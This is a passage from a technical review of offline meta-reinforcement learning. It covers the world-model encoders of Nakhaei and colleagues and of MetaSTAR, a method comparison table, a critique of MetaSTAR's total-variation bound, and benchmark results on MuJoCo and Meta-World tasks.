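Two methods from 2026 train the encoder as part of a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to a series of actions. These two methods and the one by Jeong and colleagues do not have a separate reward model for each task or relabel one task's transitions for another.

Nakhaei and colleagues compress each state into a vector x and train the encoder to support predictions several steps ahead. Their loss is

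Σₕ γʰ ( ‖D(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + ‖R(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − rₜ₊ₕ‖² ),

where D predicts the next compressed state and R the reward. After the first step, each prediction starts from the previous prediction x̂ instead of the actual state. Mistakes about the task can therefore build up over several steps, which gives the encoder more reason to put the task's dynamics into z. The policy uses the compressed states and z, but it doesn't train on imagined data.

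Nakhaei and colleagues compare this with FOCAL, CSRO, UNICORN and a version of UNICORN that predicts several steps ahead without compressing the states. They report significantly better generalization to new tasks across three benchmarks: MuJoCo, which includes most of the simulated robots described so far, Contextual DeepMind Control, and the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World. Each dataset contains 1,000 trajectories ranging from random to near-expert behaviour, so the tasks' data should overlap somewhat. In the East/North data, the velocity and a constant reward of c would be enough to predict every step without z.

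Qian and colleagues' method, MetaSTAR, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer reads a sequence of states, actions and rewards, predicts the next compressed state, and produces z from the whole sequence. Its training loss also includes FOCAL's loss. To train the policy, MetaSTAR gives the world model a stretch of real data from a task, and the model simulates what would happen next under the current policy. A penalty lowers the estimated value of simulated actions that the stored data don't support.

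The table shows what data each method generates and whether it can handle tasks that differ in their dynamics.

| Method | Data it generates for training | Different dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| CORRO | rewards and next states, or noisy rewards | yes, but not with noisy rewards |
| CSRO | none | yes |
| UNICORN | none in its main version | yes |
| SMAC | rewards for newly collected episodes | no |
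| GENTLE | actions, rewards and next states | yes |
| ReDA | simulated sequences of steps | yes, its only use |
| Nakhaei and colleagues' method | none | yes |
| MetaSTAR | imagined sequences for the policy | yes |

Qian and colleagues also give a proof that z hardly depends on the behaviour policy. If the world model's prediction loss is at most ε, the distributions of z for any two policies on the same task differ by at most √(2ε) in total variation. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

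The proof assumes that a low loss on the stored data keeps z close to the right task for every policy, including those that collected none of the data. The East/North example violates this assumption. A world model can predict the stored data perfectly while its encoder infers E from eastward movement and N from northward movement. The two directions then give completely different distributions of z within task E, although the bound implies they should be the same. In practice, training also stops reducing the prediction loss once it reaches 1, where the bound is about 1.41, more than the largest possible distance.

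The experimental results are stronger evidence for MetaSTAR than the proof is. Qian and colleagues trained on 30 tasks, tested on 10 others and let the agents collect their own contexts. They compared MetaSTAR with four baselines: FOCAL, CORRO, CSRO and UNICORN. On Ant-Dir, MetaSTAR's average return was 230, against 149 for CORRO, the best baseline. MetaSTAR also led on Walker-Param and on all four task families with sparse rewards. UNICORN did better on Cheetah-Vel (−56 against −60) and Hopper-Param (289 against 279). All these results are averages over only three seeds.

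Changing the source of the context still made a large difference in one of the sparse tasks, Point-Robot. When the methods used their own contexts instead of stored ones, MetaSTAR's score fell from 42 to 21, CORRO's from 38 to 10, and UNICORN's from 40 to 6.

Tasks outside the training range were harder still. On Ant-Dir, MetaSTAR's return in the last test episode was 269 for directions within the range and 59 for directions outside it, where the baselines scored about zero or less. On the sparse Point-Robot tasks outside the range, MetaSTAR scored 7, compared with 10 for CORRO.
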